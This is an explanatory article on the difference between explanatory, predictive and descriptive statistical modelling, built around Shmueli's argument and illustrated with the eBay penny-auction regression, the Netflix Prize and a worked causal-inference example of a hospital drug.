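# Explaining, predicting and describing with statistical models, and the case for forecasting as the ultimate aim

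## Three things a regression can be used for

A statistical model is a mathematical description of how measured quantities vary together, with an allowance for chance. Researchers use such models in three main ways. In explanatory modelling, they test or quantify causal claims. In predictive modelling, they use a model or algorithm to predict outcomes it has not yet been given. In descriptive modelling, they summarise a distribution or an association in a population, without making claims about causes or new cases.

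The same equation can be used for all three purposes, so people easily mistake one for another. Shmueli (2010) argued in *To Explain or to Predict?* that explaining and predicting require different modelling at every step. Some statisticians and forecasters go further and hold that all other modelling should serve the aim of forecasting the future.

### A regression of coin prices

Regression, the standard tool of applied statistics, relates one quantity to several others. Lucking-Reiley, Bryan and colleagues (1999), in *Pennies from eBay*, used it to study the prices of collectible one-cent coins on eBay. Their software collected data on 20,292 auctions from July and August 1999. They picked 461 in which the seller offered a single uncirculated Indian Head penny and stated its year and condition, because they could look up a book value for those coins, which is a collectors' estimate of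 a coin's worth.

For each auction they also recorded the minimum bid, the number of days the auction ran, and whether the seller had set a reserve (a secret price below which she need not sell). Buyers and sellers on eBay rate one another after a deal, so they counted the seller's positive and negative ratings too. Shmueli writes one of their regressions like this:

log(Price) = β₀ + β₁ log(BookValue) + β₂ log(MinBid) + β₃ Reserve + β₄ NumDays + β₅ PosRating + β₆ NegRating + ε

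The quantity on the left is the outcome. Those on the right are the predictors, which many authors call covariates or independent variables. Each β attached to a predictor is a coefficient, which is the difference in the average outcome between auctions that differ by one unit in that predictor and are alike in the others. The last term, ε, is the error, which stands for everything the predictors leave out. An auction's residual is the gap between its actual log price and the one the equation gives with the estimated coefficients. Ordinary regression picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of the squared residuals. Nobody bid in 127 of the 461 auctions, so Lucking-Reiley and colleagues used a variant that treats the price in those cases as unknown but below the minimum bid.

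These are their estimates. The regression they actually ran uses the logarithms of the ratings, with one added to each count to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.

| Predictor | Coefficient | Standard error | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of book value | 0.814 | 0.025 | Yes |
| Log of minimum bid | 0.007 | 0.013 | No |
| Reserve price set | 0.154 | 0.062 | Yes |
| Days the auction ran | 0.061 | 0.013 | Yes |
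| Log of positive ratings + 1 | 0.038 | 0.027 | No |
| Log of negative ratings + 1 | −0.110 | 0.046 | Yes |

Because price and book value are both in logarithms, the coefficient of 0.814 means that a coin with a 1% higher book value sold for about 0.8% more. The standard error measures how far an estimate would typically move from one sample to another. By convention, researchers call a coefficient statistically significant at the 5% level when it is at least about two standard errors from zero, because chance alone would produce an estimate that far from zero in fewer than one sample in twenty. The coefficient on negative ratings meets this threshold, at 2.4 standard errors below zero, but the coefficient on positive ratings is only 1.4 above zero, so these data don't rule out the possibility that positive ratings make no difference.

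Researchers usually sum up the fit of the whole equation with R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the equation accounts for, on a scale from 0 to 1. When Lucking-Reiley and colleagues ran an ordinary regression on the 334 auctions that drew at least one bid, R² was 0.81. (They give 0.49 for all 461, but the different method of estimation makes the two figures hard to compare.)

R² can mislead anyone who wants to predict prices at the next auction. Adding a predictor to an ordinary regression never lowers R², even if the predictor is a column of random numbers, and an equation with as many coefficients as auctions could reproduce every price exactly. Such an equation would fit the chance variation in one summer's sales and predict new ones badly, which statisticians call overfitting. Researchers usually guard against it by setting some cases aside, building the model on the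 rest, and checking its predictions on the held-out cases.

### The same equation, read three ways

Suppose a seller with 100 positive and 2 negative ratings lists a penny for seven days. The penny has a book value of $100, and the auction has a minimum bid of $10 and no reserve. With the published coefficients and a constant β₀ of −0.405, the equation gives a price of $46.68. If the seller had 8 negative ratings and everything else stayed the same, the price would be $41.35, about 11% less. The meaning of that difference depends on whether the reader is using the equation to explain, predict or describe.

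Someone describing the market would take it as a summary. Among auctions of similar coins on similar terms, coins from sellers with more complaints sold for less, by roughly this much. The description succeeds if it holds for the whole population of such auctions as well as for the 461 in the sample. It doesn't explain why the prices differ.

A seller worried about her reputation needs a stronger result, an estimate of how much she would lose if six more buyers complained and nothing else about her listings changed. Lucking-Reiley and colleagues interpret their result this way, writing that a 1% increase in negative ratings "causes a 0.11% decrease in auction price". *On the uses and abuses of regression models* (Carlin and Moreno-Betancur, 2023) similarly defines a causal purpose as finding how much outcomes would differ under a particular intervention. An explanatory model succeeds when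 its estimate matches the intervention's actual effect, which a small standard error cannot guarantee. Shmueli points out that the coin researchers had no good measure of how attractive a listing's photographs and wording were. If sellers who get more complaints also take poor photographs, the coefficient on ratings includes some of the photographs' effect on price.

The third reader is a dealer who wants to predict the final price of an auction that is still open. For her, $41.35 is an estimate to act on, and the model succeeds if its estimates are close to the actual prices of auctions that weren't used to build it. It doesn't matter to her whether complaints or photographs lower the price, as long as the two stay correlated. But she needs evidence of how accurate the model is on new auctions, which the coin study doesn't provide because its R² comes from the same auctions used to estimate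 the coefficients. Studies designed to forecast auction prices report their errors on held-out auctions and compare them with those of rival methods.

Shmueli adds in the lecture slides *To Explain To Predict or To Describe?* that explanatory and descriptive models concern the average unit in a population, while a predictive model has to produce a value for each individual unit. A researcher can estimate the average penalty for complaints quite precisely and still be far off in predicting the price of a particular penny.

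The three readings differ most clearly in a regression that Lucking-Reiley and colleagues ran on all 20,292 auctions, for most of which they had no book value. In this regression, the coefficients on positive and negative ratings both changed sign. Sellers with more positive ratings got lower prices. By the published coefficient, a seller with 1,000 of them got about 8% less than one with 10, other predictors being equal. The coefficient on negative ratings became positive, and the paper marks it as significant, though the standard error printed beneath it is larger than the coefficient. Their explanation is that highly rated sellers tended to deal in cheaper pennies.

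The flipped result is wrong as a causal claim, and they call it spurious. The kind of coin a seller deals in affects her prices and may well affect how many ratings she collects. Such a common cause, called a confounder, makes an association differ from an effect. The result is still sound as a description, because highly rated sellers' auctions did end at lower prices that summer. A dealer without access to book values would also be right to use it to predict prices, lowering her estimate when a seller has a long record of praise.

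Authors do not always separate these readings. *Pennies from eBay* (Reiley, Bryan and colleagues, 2007), the journal version of the coin study, presents the study as "an exploratory analysis", which suggests description, but then makes the causal claim that ratings have a measurable effect on prices. Carlin and Moreno-Betancur warn against the related habit of printing a table of coefficients as if each were the causal effect of its predictor, which the epidemiologists Westreich and Greenland named the "Table 2 fallacy". No reasonable set of assumptions makes all of the coefficients causal effects at once. The table above makes this mistake easy, and the coin researchers drew their conclusions about ratings, reserves and auction length by reading down one column.

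### What to do with the number of bidders

Auctions with more bidders generally end at a higher price, but Lucking-Reiley and colleagues deliberately leave the number of bids out of their equation. They agree that it "clearly matters" but exclude it because it is endogenous, meaning that it depends on bidders' choices, which respond to the same things that affect the price. They checked this with separate regressions that had the number of bids as the outcome. The number of bids rose with the seller's positive ratings, fell with negative ones, and fell steeply as the minimum bid increased.

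So a bad record may lower the price partly by keeping bidders away. A regression that compared only auctions with equal numbers of bidders would miss that part of the harm and understate the cost of complaints. A seller who wants to know the full cost of a complaint is better off leaving the number of bidders out of the regression.

A forecaster pricing the auction as it opens leaves out the final count too, but only because it does not exist yet. She could build a model from closed auctions with the final count among its predictors, and it might look very accurate on those auctions, but she would have no final count to enter on opening day.

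Halfway through the auction, she still lacks the final count, but she can see how many people have bid so far, when they came in, and how the price has climbed. *Forecasting online auction prices* (Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2007) describes a model by Wolfgang Jank, Shmueli and Shanshan Wang that uses this kind of information. It was built with data from 190 week-long auctions of Xbox consoles and a Harry Potter book. The model combines what is known at the start, such as the opening price and the seller's reputation, with the competition, the current price and how fast the price is moving as the auction runs. According to the school, it had low errors and beat standard methods, which badly underestimated how prices would rise. *Real-time forecasting of online auctions via functional K-nearest neighbors* (Zhang, Jank and Shmueli, 2010) describes a method that forecasts from past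 auctions with similar products, sellers and price paths, giving the closest matches the most weight.

Someone who only wants to describe the summer's trading has no such restrictions. A table of average closing prices by final number of bids would be a useful description, although it couldn't be used to measure the cost of a complaint or to predict a closing price on the first day of an auction.

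### Prediction and forecasting

The dealer pricing an open auction is making both a prediction and a forecast. A prediction is a statement about an unobserved value, which may lie in the past, present or future. A forecast is a prediction about the future that uses only what is known when it is made.

Many predictions are not forecasts. A doctor who judges from a child's symptoms that the bowel is blocked is predicting something that is already true or false. If she then judges whether treatment will clear the blockage, she is making a forecast. Carlin and Moreno-Betancur discuss a regression built from 282 cases to make such forecasts. A statistician who fills in an income left blank on a survey is estimating a figure the respondent could have written down. When economists estimate a quarter's output in its last days, most of that production has already happened, but nobody has finished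 counting it.

The coin data show why the difference matters. Suppose a researcher fits the regression to most of the 461 auctions and tests it on the rest. The test auctions come from the same few weeks and the same group of buyers. A forecast for the following December would have to be accurate despite whatever changed in between, on a site that was growing by more than 10% a month, according to Lucking-Reiley and colleagues.

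The literature uses "prediction" and "forecasting" inconsistently. Shmueli's definition of predictive modelling covers "new or future observations" and includes forecasting as a special case, whereas Carlin and Moreno-Betancur define a predictive purpose by future values alone. Green, Graefe and Armstrong describe forecasting as "making statements about the as yet unknown", which would include the doctor's diagnosis. The OTexts textbook page *Forecasting, planning and goals* uses the word only for the future. An encyclopedia entry, *Prediction and Forecasting, Economic*, allows that the target of a prediction could lie in the past or present but treats the future as the forecaster's main concern.

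Whole sciences also use the words differently. The philosopher Northcott notes in *Prediction versus Accommodation in Economics* that an earthquake "prediction" is a definite claim and an earthquake "forecast" is a probability, whereas climate predictions are probabilistic and weather forecasts are definite. He uses the two words interchangeably, always for the future. He adds that in other contexts "prediction" can mean just what a model implies for the data it was built on. In that sense, all 461 coin prices have a "prediction", including those the researchers used to fit the equation.

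## Shmueli's argument that explaining and predicting need different modelling

Statisticians already knew that the best model for explaining may not be the best for predicting, but they discussed this mainly as a matter of choosing between candidate models. In 2010, Shmueli argued that the difference affects a study from its design through to the final report. She was responding to researchers in economics, psychology, education and other fields, who used statistical models almost entirely to test causal theories and often assumed that a model with high explanatory power would also predict well. By explanatory power she means the strength of the relationship a model indicates, which researchers usually report as R² and statistical significance. Predictive power is how accurately a model predicts cases that were not used to build it.

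### Constructs and measurements

Theories in the social sciences are about constructs, such as trust, poverty or anger, and researchers can only test them using imperfect measurements of those constructs. One of Shmueli's examples is Gefen, Karahanna and Straub's 2003 study of online shopping. They hypothesized that people are more willing to use a shopping website if they find it useful and easy to use. To test this, they gave students a questionnaire with a seven-point scale and got 213 usable responses.

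Shmueli writes a theory as 𝒴 = ℱ(𝒳), meaning that a construct 𝒳 causes a construct 𝒴 through some function ℱ. The data contain only the measurements X and Y, so the researcher replaces ℱ with a statistical model f, such as E(Y) = f(X), which gives the average of Y for each value of X. Theories are rarely detailed enough to determine a single f, so researchers often try several.

An explanatory modeller uses the measurements to estimate f, and wants f to match ℱ as closely as possible because she will use it to draw conclusions about the constructs. A predictive modeller is interested in the measurements themselves, and can use any f that gives accurate values of Y for new cases. Shmueli therefore argues that even when a theory is correct, a different function and different variables may predict better than the ones the theory suggests. For example, Shmueli and Koppius (2011) explain in *Predictive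 Analytics in Information Systems Research* that a proxy for the true cause, or even a confounder, can be the better predictor if researchers can measure it more precisely and it correlates more strongly with the outcome.

### Four contrasts

Shmueli groups the differences under four contrasts. One is between causation and association. In an explanatory model, f represents a causal function, and the researcher assumes that X causes Y. In a predictive model, f only has to capture an association between X and Y.

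The contrast between theory and data is about where f comes from. An explanatory modeller constructs it from the theory so that she can interpret each coefficient as evidence about a hypothesis. A predictive modeller often lets an algorithm find f in the data and doesn't need to be able to interpret it, although she may want to.

Explanatory modelling is also retrospective, in that it tests existing hypotheses, whereas predictive modelling is prospective. A predictive model has to work on new cases, using only the information available at the time of prediction.

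Bias is the error from giving f the wrong form, and variance is the error from estimating f from one sample when another would have given a somewhat different answer. Explanatory modellers try to minimize bias, because a biased f misrepresents the theory. Predictive modellers minimize the combination of the two, so they will accept a model they know to be slightly wrong if its estimates vary less from sample to sample.

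More data may remove some of these contrasts but not others. Shmueli quotes the statisticians Konishi and Kitagawa, who write that the gap between finding the true structure and predicting well may vanish if the data are unlimited or free of noise. That is plausible for bias and variance, since a larger sample reduces variance and leaves less reason to accept bias. But a larger sample does not show that an association is causal. In the coin study, even an estimate from a million auctions would mix the effect of complaints with the effect of poor photographs if nobody had measured the photographs.

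### From study design to the final model

Most of the 2010 paper describes how explaining and predicting differ at each step of a study. An explanatory study needs enough cases to estimate its coefficients with reasonable precision, and beyond that point more data add little. A predictive study usually needs more, because the researcher often has to learn the form of f from the data and must also set cases aside for testing. Shmueli adds that predicting individuals takes more data than estimating averages because individual outcomes are more uncertain. That reason is weaker, since a larger sample can't remove variation that the predictors don't capture.

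When the cases fall into groups, such as pupils in schools, the goal also affects how to spread the sample. Shmueli cites a 2005 study by Afshartous and de Leeuw, who found that making groups larger often improves prediction more than adding groups does, while adding groups improves estimation more. A researcher who wants to predict the marks of new pupils at particular schools should therefore sample many pupils from each, and one who wants to estimate how schools affect marks should sample more schools. Afshartous and de Leeuw also found that a model that accounted for the grouping, as theory would recommend, predicted their data worse than one that ignored it.

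Missing data can be useful to a predictive modeller. If companies that commit fraud tend to leave items out of their financial statements, the omission helps to predict fraud, and the modeller can add a variable that records it. Statisticians consider that technique unsatisfactory for explanation. An explanatory researcher can drop incomplete cases if there are only a few, but someone who has to make a prediction for an incomplete case cannot drop it.

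Explanatory and predictive modellers also choose variables differently. An explanatory modeller chooses them by their role in the theory. To find out whether health insurance leads people to see the doctor more often, she has to allow for how healthy people are, because health is a confounder. Someone predicting the number of visits can ignore confounding, but needs every variable to be available when the prediction is made. In Shmueli's example, the barrel helps to explain the quality of a finished wine, but can't be used to predict the quality while the grapes are still on the vine. Similarly, today's oil price may help to explain today's airfares, but someone forecasting next month's fares doesn't yet know next month's oil price, and would have to use an earlier price or forecast the oil price first.

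Two families of methods suit prediction because they accept some bias to reduce variance. Shrinkage methods pull a regression's coefficients towards zero, and some remove predictors. Ensembles combine the predictions of several models, often by averaging them. Shmueli considers both unsuitable for explanation, along with neural networks and other algorithms whose workings are hard to relate to a theory. She draws on the statistician Leo Breiman, who complained in 2001 that his profession relied almost exclusively on models of how the data arose and neglected algorithms that treat the process as unknown. Breiman also thought that accuracy and simplicity conflict. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) disputes this as a general rule. Many different models often predict about equally well, which Breiman called the Rashomon effect, and some of them may be simple, such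 as a carefully optimized decision tree.

So neither a model's transparency nor its technique is a reliable guide to its purpose. *From inference to prediction* (2026), a study of machine learning in science, labels linear and logistic regression as techniques for inference, and neural networks and ensembles as techniques for prediction. These labels make it possible to classify techniques in bulk, but they do not match Shmueli's distinction, under which the same regression can belong to an explanatory or a predictive study.

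When checking a model, an explanatory modeller worries about multicollinearity, or close correlation between predictors. It inflates the standard errors and makes it hard to tell how much each predictor contributes. It is much less of a problem for prediction, which doesn't require separating those contributions.

Explanatory and predictive modellers also treat weak variables differently. Medical researchers often include smoking in a model of a health condition whether or not it is statistically significant, because they have good theoretical reasons to. A predictive modeller asks only whether a variable improves predictions for new cases. Shmueli shows in an appendix that dropping a variable with a small coefficient sometimes improves these predictions, even if the coefficient is significant and the variable belongs in the model according to the theory.

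Shmueli and Koppius redesign the shopping study to show how these choices work together. Their version would predict the intentions of new shoppers who answer the same questionnaire without the questions about intention, perhaps so that a shop could adapt its website to each visitor. The predictors would be the answers to individual questions, with no need to combine them into constructs. Any bias from asking people to fill in a questionnaire would be harmless, because the new shoppers would fill one in too. Since 213 cases are too few to set some aside, the researchers would use cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the model to most of the data and testing it on the small part left out.

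### The Netflix Prize

Shmueli's main example of predictive modelling is a contest that Netflix, then a DVD rental service, announced in 2006. The company released a huge set of film ratings, each with the user's ID and the film's title. It offered $1 million to anyone who could predict a separate test set of ratings at least 10% more accurately than its own recommendation system. Three teams that had combined won in 2009. One of them came from AT&T's research laboratory and had described its methods in a 2008 report.

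The AT&T team found that knowing which films a person had chosen to rate was helpful, whatever the ratings were. The most accurate models used matrix factorization, which compresses the table of users and films into a few numerical dimensions that need not correspond to anything a viewer would recognize. It was easier to gain accuracy by blending several simple models than by building a more complex one. Information about the films, such as the director and the actors, did not help. Shmueli writes that adding it reduced accuracy, but in the passage she quotes, the team says only that it could not improve models that were already well tuned.

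She then imagines a study that uses the same ratings to explain why people like the films they do. The researchers would start with causal hypotheses and define constructs that link features of films and viewers to preferences. They would have to add data on these features, which the AT&T team had found useless. They could not use matrix factorization or blending, because nobody could relate the results to the hypotheses. Instead, they would use a statistical model that allowed for the links between ratings by the same person or of the same film, and judge it by its explanatory power.

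An explanatory study would face a further difficulty because, as *The Statistical Compass* (2026) points out, the ratings on a recommendation service are not a random sample of people's preferences. They depend on which films the service shows, how it displays them, what it recommended before and what people choose to watch. A model can predict these ratings very well but still be unable to estimate what people would have liked if every film had been equally visible. People's choices of which films to rate gave the AT&T team useful information, but they would bias a study that tried to explain taste.

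The contest gives good evidence about the predictive side of Shmueli's comparison, because the test set showed which methods predicted best. The explanatory side is a thought experiment, since nobody in her account builds the explanatory model and measures how much worse it predicts.

### An audit of information systems research

Shmueli and Koppius looked for evidence of the confusion in information systems, a field that studies how people and organizations use computing. They searched all 1,072 papers that two leading journals, *MIS Quarterly* and *Information Systems Research*, published between 1990 and 2006, and found "predictive", "predicting" or "forecasting" in 259. They examined these by hand and removed papers that had no empirical model or used the language loosely, for example by calling every independent variable a "predictor". That left 52 papers with a predictive goal or a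 claim about predictive power.

They then checked whether each paper had tested its predictions on cases outside the sample used to build the model and had used a suitable measure of accuracy. Seven papers did both, five of the 23 that had set out to predict and two of the 29 that had set out to explain but also made predictive claims. The other 45 inferred predictive power from explanatory power, using measures such as R² and p-values.

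The audit shows that authors rarely tested predictions, even when they made predictive claims. It cannot show how often those claims were wrong, since some of the 45 models may have predicted well. It also covers only two journals in one field and stops in 2006. In a cursory search, Shmueli found the same mistake in other fields. An ecology paper on forest beetles used R² to measure predictive power, and a study of heart disease compared the "predictive power" of depression and cerebrovascular disease using estimates from the same sample used to fit the model.

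More recently, Carlin and Moreno-Betancur reviewed 57 papers published in three clinical journals in June 2022. They judged that 25 of the 36 papers that used regression misused it, most commonly by fitting a model with many variables without working out the precise aim of the study. This fault is broader than the one in the audit, and the reviewers were looking for examples of a problem they had already diagnosed, but their findings suggest that unclear aims remain common.

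### Six scientific uses of prediction

Shmueli wants scientists to predict as well as explain. She says many of them regard prediction as useful in practice but unscientific. She and Koppius list six ways prediction can help to build and test theories, and they illustrate most of them with published studies.

Prediction can suggest new theories, because algorithms may pick up patterns that nobody had hypothesized. Shmueli and Koppius cite a study of what affects broadband adoption in Australian households, which produced a new construct, "technophilia". Prediction can also help researchers develop measures, by showing which way of measuring a construct predicts best. Finally, it can improve an existing explanatory model. One predictive study found that the effect of computing investment on hospitals' productivity varied with how much the hospitals spent on other things, which could explain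 the mixed results of earlier work.

Another use is to compare theories that fit the data equally well. Keil and colleagues tested four theories of why organizations keep putting money into failing projects, and the four models had similar explanatory power. When the researchers used them to classify projects, all four did well on projects that had escalated in this way, but only two also did well on projects that had not. The same study illustrates a fifth use, assessing a theory's practical relevance. The best model correctly classified 77% of the escalated projects and 71% of the others, and these figures are more meaningful to a manager than a p-value.

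The sixth use is to find out how predictable something is. If an explanatory model predicts almost as well as the best predictive model available, there may be little left to learn about the phenomenon. If it predicts much worse, the theory is probably missing something important. Collopy and colleagues found that simple linear models forecast spending on information systems better than models based on a theory of how technologies spread. Supporters of the theory dismissed the simple models as black boxes, but later developed better explanatory models.

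Comparing theories by how well they predict is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. If a less accurate account of the causes can predict better than a true one, as Shmueli maintains, then better predictions do not necessarily indicate a better theory. She acknowledges this in her appendix, where she quotes a warning against treating the model with higher predictive validity as truer. The benchmark is also limited because it reflects the best data and methods so far, and both can improve.

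### Two dimensions

Shmueli treats explanatory power and predictive power as two separate dimensions rather than opposite ends of one scale, and she expects most models to have some of each. Her extreme cases include Ptolemy's astronomy, which sailors used for navigation long after astronomers had shown its account of the heavens to be wrong, and string theory, which physicists value as an explanation although they cannot currently test its predictions.

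Shmueli concludes that researchers should choose their main goal in advance, because they can't optimize a model for explanation and prediction at once. She also recommends that they report how well the finished model explains and how well it predicts, whichever goal they chose.

The second recommendation is easier to follow for explanatory models, because anyone can test their predictions on held-out data. Shmueli says that researchers usually cannot assess the explanatory power of a predictive model, because it has no causal theory behind it, so she asks only that they discuss how their results relate to theory. The explanatory axis also does not fully measure explanatory power, because R² and significance tests capture only the strength of an association.

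Shmueli and Koppius write that explaining and predicting are "not entirely mutually exclusive", though there is a tension between them, and a model that serves both will have to compromise. A researcher might build an explanatory model, test its predictions and revise it if they are too poor. Or she might give up some accuracy for a predictive model that she can explain to its users. According to *Predictive economics* (2025), some economists consider the two aims complementary, while others regard prediction as a distinct scientific aim.

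### Description and the meaning of explanation

The 2010 paper gives description only a short section and a footnote, even though Shmueli calls it the kind of modelling that statisticians use and develop most. In the footnote, she suggests that description could be a third dimension. She took this up in later lecture slides, which show how the same regression would differ under each aim. To explain, Shmueli picks one coefficient of interest and chooses the other variables to prevent confounding. To describe, she includes variables related to the outcome and keeps those that are statistically significant. To predict, she keeps whatever improves accuracy on new cases. She judges a descriptive model by how well it fits, provided that the fit carries over to the population.

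Shmueli illustrates the difference between describing and predicting with an election poll, which can accurately describe how people feel today and still predict the result poorly.

Shmueli's rule for descriptive models is open to question. Carlin and Moreno-Betancur say that statisticians have long known that choosing variables by their p-values is flawed, and that researchers often adjust for other variables in descriptive studies without a clear reason. They would first define the quantity they want to estimate in the population, and only then ask whether they need a regression to estimate it.

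They make a related criticism of how Shmueli treats explanation. She defines explanatory modelling by what social scientists usually do, which is to fit regressions to observational data and rely on the theory to justify a causal reading. She knows that many statisticians disapprove, and she mentions experiments and specialized methods of causal inference as the proper alternatives. But her account of the explanatory path is mostly an account of the common practice. Carlin and Moreno-Betancur object that she did not base it on explicit estimands. An estimand is the quantity that a study is trying to estimate, and researchers can define it before choosing any model. For a treatment that people either receive or don't, the usual causal estimand is

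E(Y¹) − E(Y⁰),

where Y¹ is the outcome a person would have with the treatment and Y⁰ the outcome the same person would have without it. The difference is the average effect of treating everyone compared with treating no one.

Defining the goal this way changes some of Shmueli's advice. She says neural networks and similar algorithms are ill-suited to explanation because nobody can match them to a theory. But a researcher who wants to estimate an average effect doesn't need to interpret every part of the model. Carlin and Moreno-Betancur note that some methods of estimating causal effects can use machine learning to adjust for many confounders.

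The main distinction survives the criticism, and arguably becomes clearer. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) defines the goal of prediction as finding the function f that minimizes

E[ℓ(Y, f(X))],

where ℓ is the cost of an error and the average is over the cases in which people will actually use the model. This is a different quantity from an average treatment effect, so a method can get one right and the other wrong. The argument no longer depends on the habits of social scientists.

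Shmueli and her critics now agree that researchers should settle the purpose of a study first. In *"Identifying variables that independently predict…" is not a well-defined research task*, Carlin (2025) welcomed efforts to classify research questions as descriptive, predictive or causal. In a commentary the same year, Shmueli wrote that she strongly supported Carlin and Moreno-Betancur's position on regression.

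## The case for causal explanation as the main aim

People who put causal explanation first usually give two reasons. The first is that science tries to find out how the world works, and a model can predict well without revealing that. The second is that anyone choosing what to do needs to know what each option would change. The statistician Emanuel Parzen put the first reason bluntly in 2001, in a passage that Shmueli quotes. He called the two goals of data analysis "management" and "science", and wrote that management seeks profit while science seeks truth.

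The second reason doesn't fit Parzen's division, because managers choose actions too. A hospital manager with no interest in science still needs to know whether a drug saves lives. For a long time statistics offered her little help unless someone had run an experiment. Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018) recount in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* that the founders of modern statistics accepted causal conclusions from randomized experiments but not from observational data, where researchers only record what happened. Scientists still used observational data to try to answer causal questions, often with unsuitable methods. Analyses that ignored basic causal considerations led a generation of doctors to believe that hormone therapy after the menopause reduced heart disease. Meanwhile, a few statisticians, epidemiologists, economists and computer scientists worked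 out formal methods for estimating causal effects from observational data.

### Seeing a treatment and imposing it

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with the same disease, half of them severely ill. Its doctors give a new drug mostly to the severe cases.

| | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 120 (30%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
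| Mild | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| All | 500 | 125 (25%) | 500 | 80 (16%) |

Treated patients die more often than untreated ones overall, but less often among both the severe and the mild cases. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens here because 80% of the treated patients are severely ill, compared with 20% of the untreated.

Let X be 1 for patients who get the drug and 0 for the rest, let Z be severity, and let Y be 1 for patients who die and 0 for those who live, so that the average of Y is the death rate. The death rate among patients seen with treatment x is

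E(Y | X = x) = Σ E(Y | X = x, Z = z) P(Z = z | X = x),

where the sum runs over the levels of severity. For treated patients this is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%. The death rate if the hospital imposed treatment x on everyone is E(Yˣ). If severity is the only confounder, it equals

E(Yˣ) = Σ E(Y | X = x, Z = z) P(Z = z).

This "g-formula" uses the same death rates but weights them by how common each level of severity is among all patients. Treating everyone would give 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%, and treating no one would give 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%. So the drug lowers the death rate by 7.5 percentage points, although it appears to raise it by 9 in the raw comparison. Researchers who use the causal diagrams that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed write the raw death rate as p(y | x) and the reweighted one as p(y | do(x)), where "do" marks a value that someone has imposed.

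The raw association is the right one to use for prediction. A ward planner who knows only that a patient is on the drug should put the risk of death at 25%. But a manager who mistook the association for an effect and withdrew the drug would raise deaths from 205 to 250. Giving the drug to everyone would instead cut deaths to 175.

Even the planner's figure depends on which patients doctors choose to treat. *From algorithms to action* points out that models of patients' outcomes rely on doctors continuing to make the same treatment decisions. If the hospital began treating everyone, 17.5% of treated patients would die, and the planner's 25% would be wrong.

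### What the calculation assumes

Carlin and Moreno-Betancur set out three assumptions behind the g-formula. "Consistency" requires that the treatment in the data be well defined and the same as the one being proposed. "Positivity" requires that every kind of patient could have received the drug or gone without it. If no mild patient had ever taken it, we could not learn from the records what it does for mild cases. "Conditional exchangeability" requires that, among equally severe patients, the treated and the untreated are otherwise comparable. We cannot confirm this last assumption from the death rates, but someone who knows how the hospital's doctors prescribe might be able to defend it.

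Causal diagrams help researchers decide which variables to adjust for. Each arrow in a diagram runs from a cause to its effect, so in this case arrows run from severity to the drug, from severity to death, and from the drug to death. The route from the drug back to severity and on to death is a "back-door path", which would make the drug and death associated even if the drug had no effect. Comparing patients whose illness is equally severe blocks this path.

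Adjusting for the wrong variable can bias a causal estimate, as an example from Hernán and colleagues shows. Suppose researchers want to estimate the effect of smoking during pregnancy on infant mortality. Birthweight is strongly associated with both, so an algorithm that selects variables by association may well adjust for it. But smoking affects birthweight, so this adjustment biases the estimate. Among babies with low birthweight, those whose mothers smoked die less often than those whose mothers didn't, which makes smoking look protective. The usual explanation is that low birthweight is more likely to have a more dangerous cause, such as a birth defect, when the mother didn't smoke. Using birthweight causes no such problem when the aim is to predict which newborns are at risk.

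### How researchers judge a causal claim

The best evidence for a causal claim usually comes from randomization. If the hospital decided by coin toss who got the drug, severe cases would be about equally common in both groups, and so would every other cause of death, including those nobody had thought of. In an ideal trial E(Y | X = x) equals E(Yˣ), so comparing death rates gives the effect. But trials are often impractical, unethical or too slow, and real ones lose patients or include people who don't take the treatment.

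Without a trial, researchers need an identification argument, a set of reasons why their data can reveal the effect they want to measure. Engel (2022) describes three strategies in *Causal and Predictive Modeling in Computational Social Science*, drawing on the sociologists Morgan and Winship. Researchers can adjust for variables that block every back-door path. They can use an "instrument", something that changes who gets the treatment but affects the outcome only through the treatment. Or they can trace the whole mechanism by which the treatment works and add up the effects along it. Hernán and colleagues teach their students to describe the randomized trial they would ideally have run, the "target trial", and then imitate it as closely as the records allow.

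Some of the assumptions can be tested. A causal diagram implies that certain variables will be unrelated once others are held fixed, and *Reflection on modern methods* recommends checking these implications against the data. A failed check is evidence against the diagram, but a passed check is weaker evidence for it because, as Engel notes, a good fit cannot rule out other models with the same implications. He quotes Pearl's view that causal claims from observational studies always rest partly on "untested theoretical assumptions".

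Statisticians disagree about the value of more traditional checks, such as looking for patterns in a regression's residuals. Sauerbrei, Ambrogi and colleagues (2025) defend them in *Regression Models* as a way to avoid strong bias. Carlin and Moreno-Betancur reply in *Rejoinder to Commentaries* (2025) that these checks can distract from the biases that matter for the question. Both points apply to the hospital example, where residuals might reveal that the drug helps severe patients more than mild ones but would not reveal a confounder that nobody recorded.

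Researchers use sensitivity analysis to estimate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. The bias from leaving out a variable is roughly the difference in how common it is in the two groups, multiplied by its effect on the outcome. Severe illness is 60 percentage points more common among treated patients and adds 27.5 points to the risk of death on average. Leaving it out therefore shifts the comparison by 0.6 × 27.5 = 16.5 points, the gap between an apparent harm of 9 points and a true benefit of 7.5. If, at each level of severity, frailty were 25 points more common among untreated patients and added 30 points to the risk, it would account for the whole 7.5-point benefit. Whether to believe that the drug works then depends on whether the doctors could have missed a confounder that strong.

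Replication also helps, but its value depends on the new study's design. Repeating the study at a hospital with the same prescribing habits would produce the same misleading 9-point gap. If doctors at the second hospital prescribed without regard to severity, the new study would show the 7.5-point benefit, and the conflicting results would alert researchers to the problem.

R² measures none of this. In the hospital's data, the misleading comparison of treated and untreated patients has an R² of about 1.2%. A perfect randomized trial of the same drug, with half the patients treated, would have an R² of about 0.8%, so the misleading comparison fits better. Severity alone gives about 8.1%, and adding the drug raises that only to 8.7%. A researcher who chose variables for their contribution to fit might therefore drop the drug, even if she wanted to know its effect.

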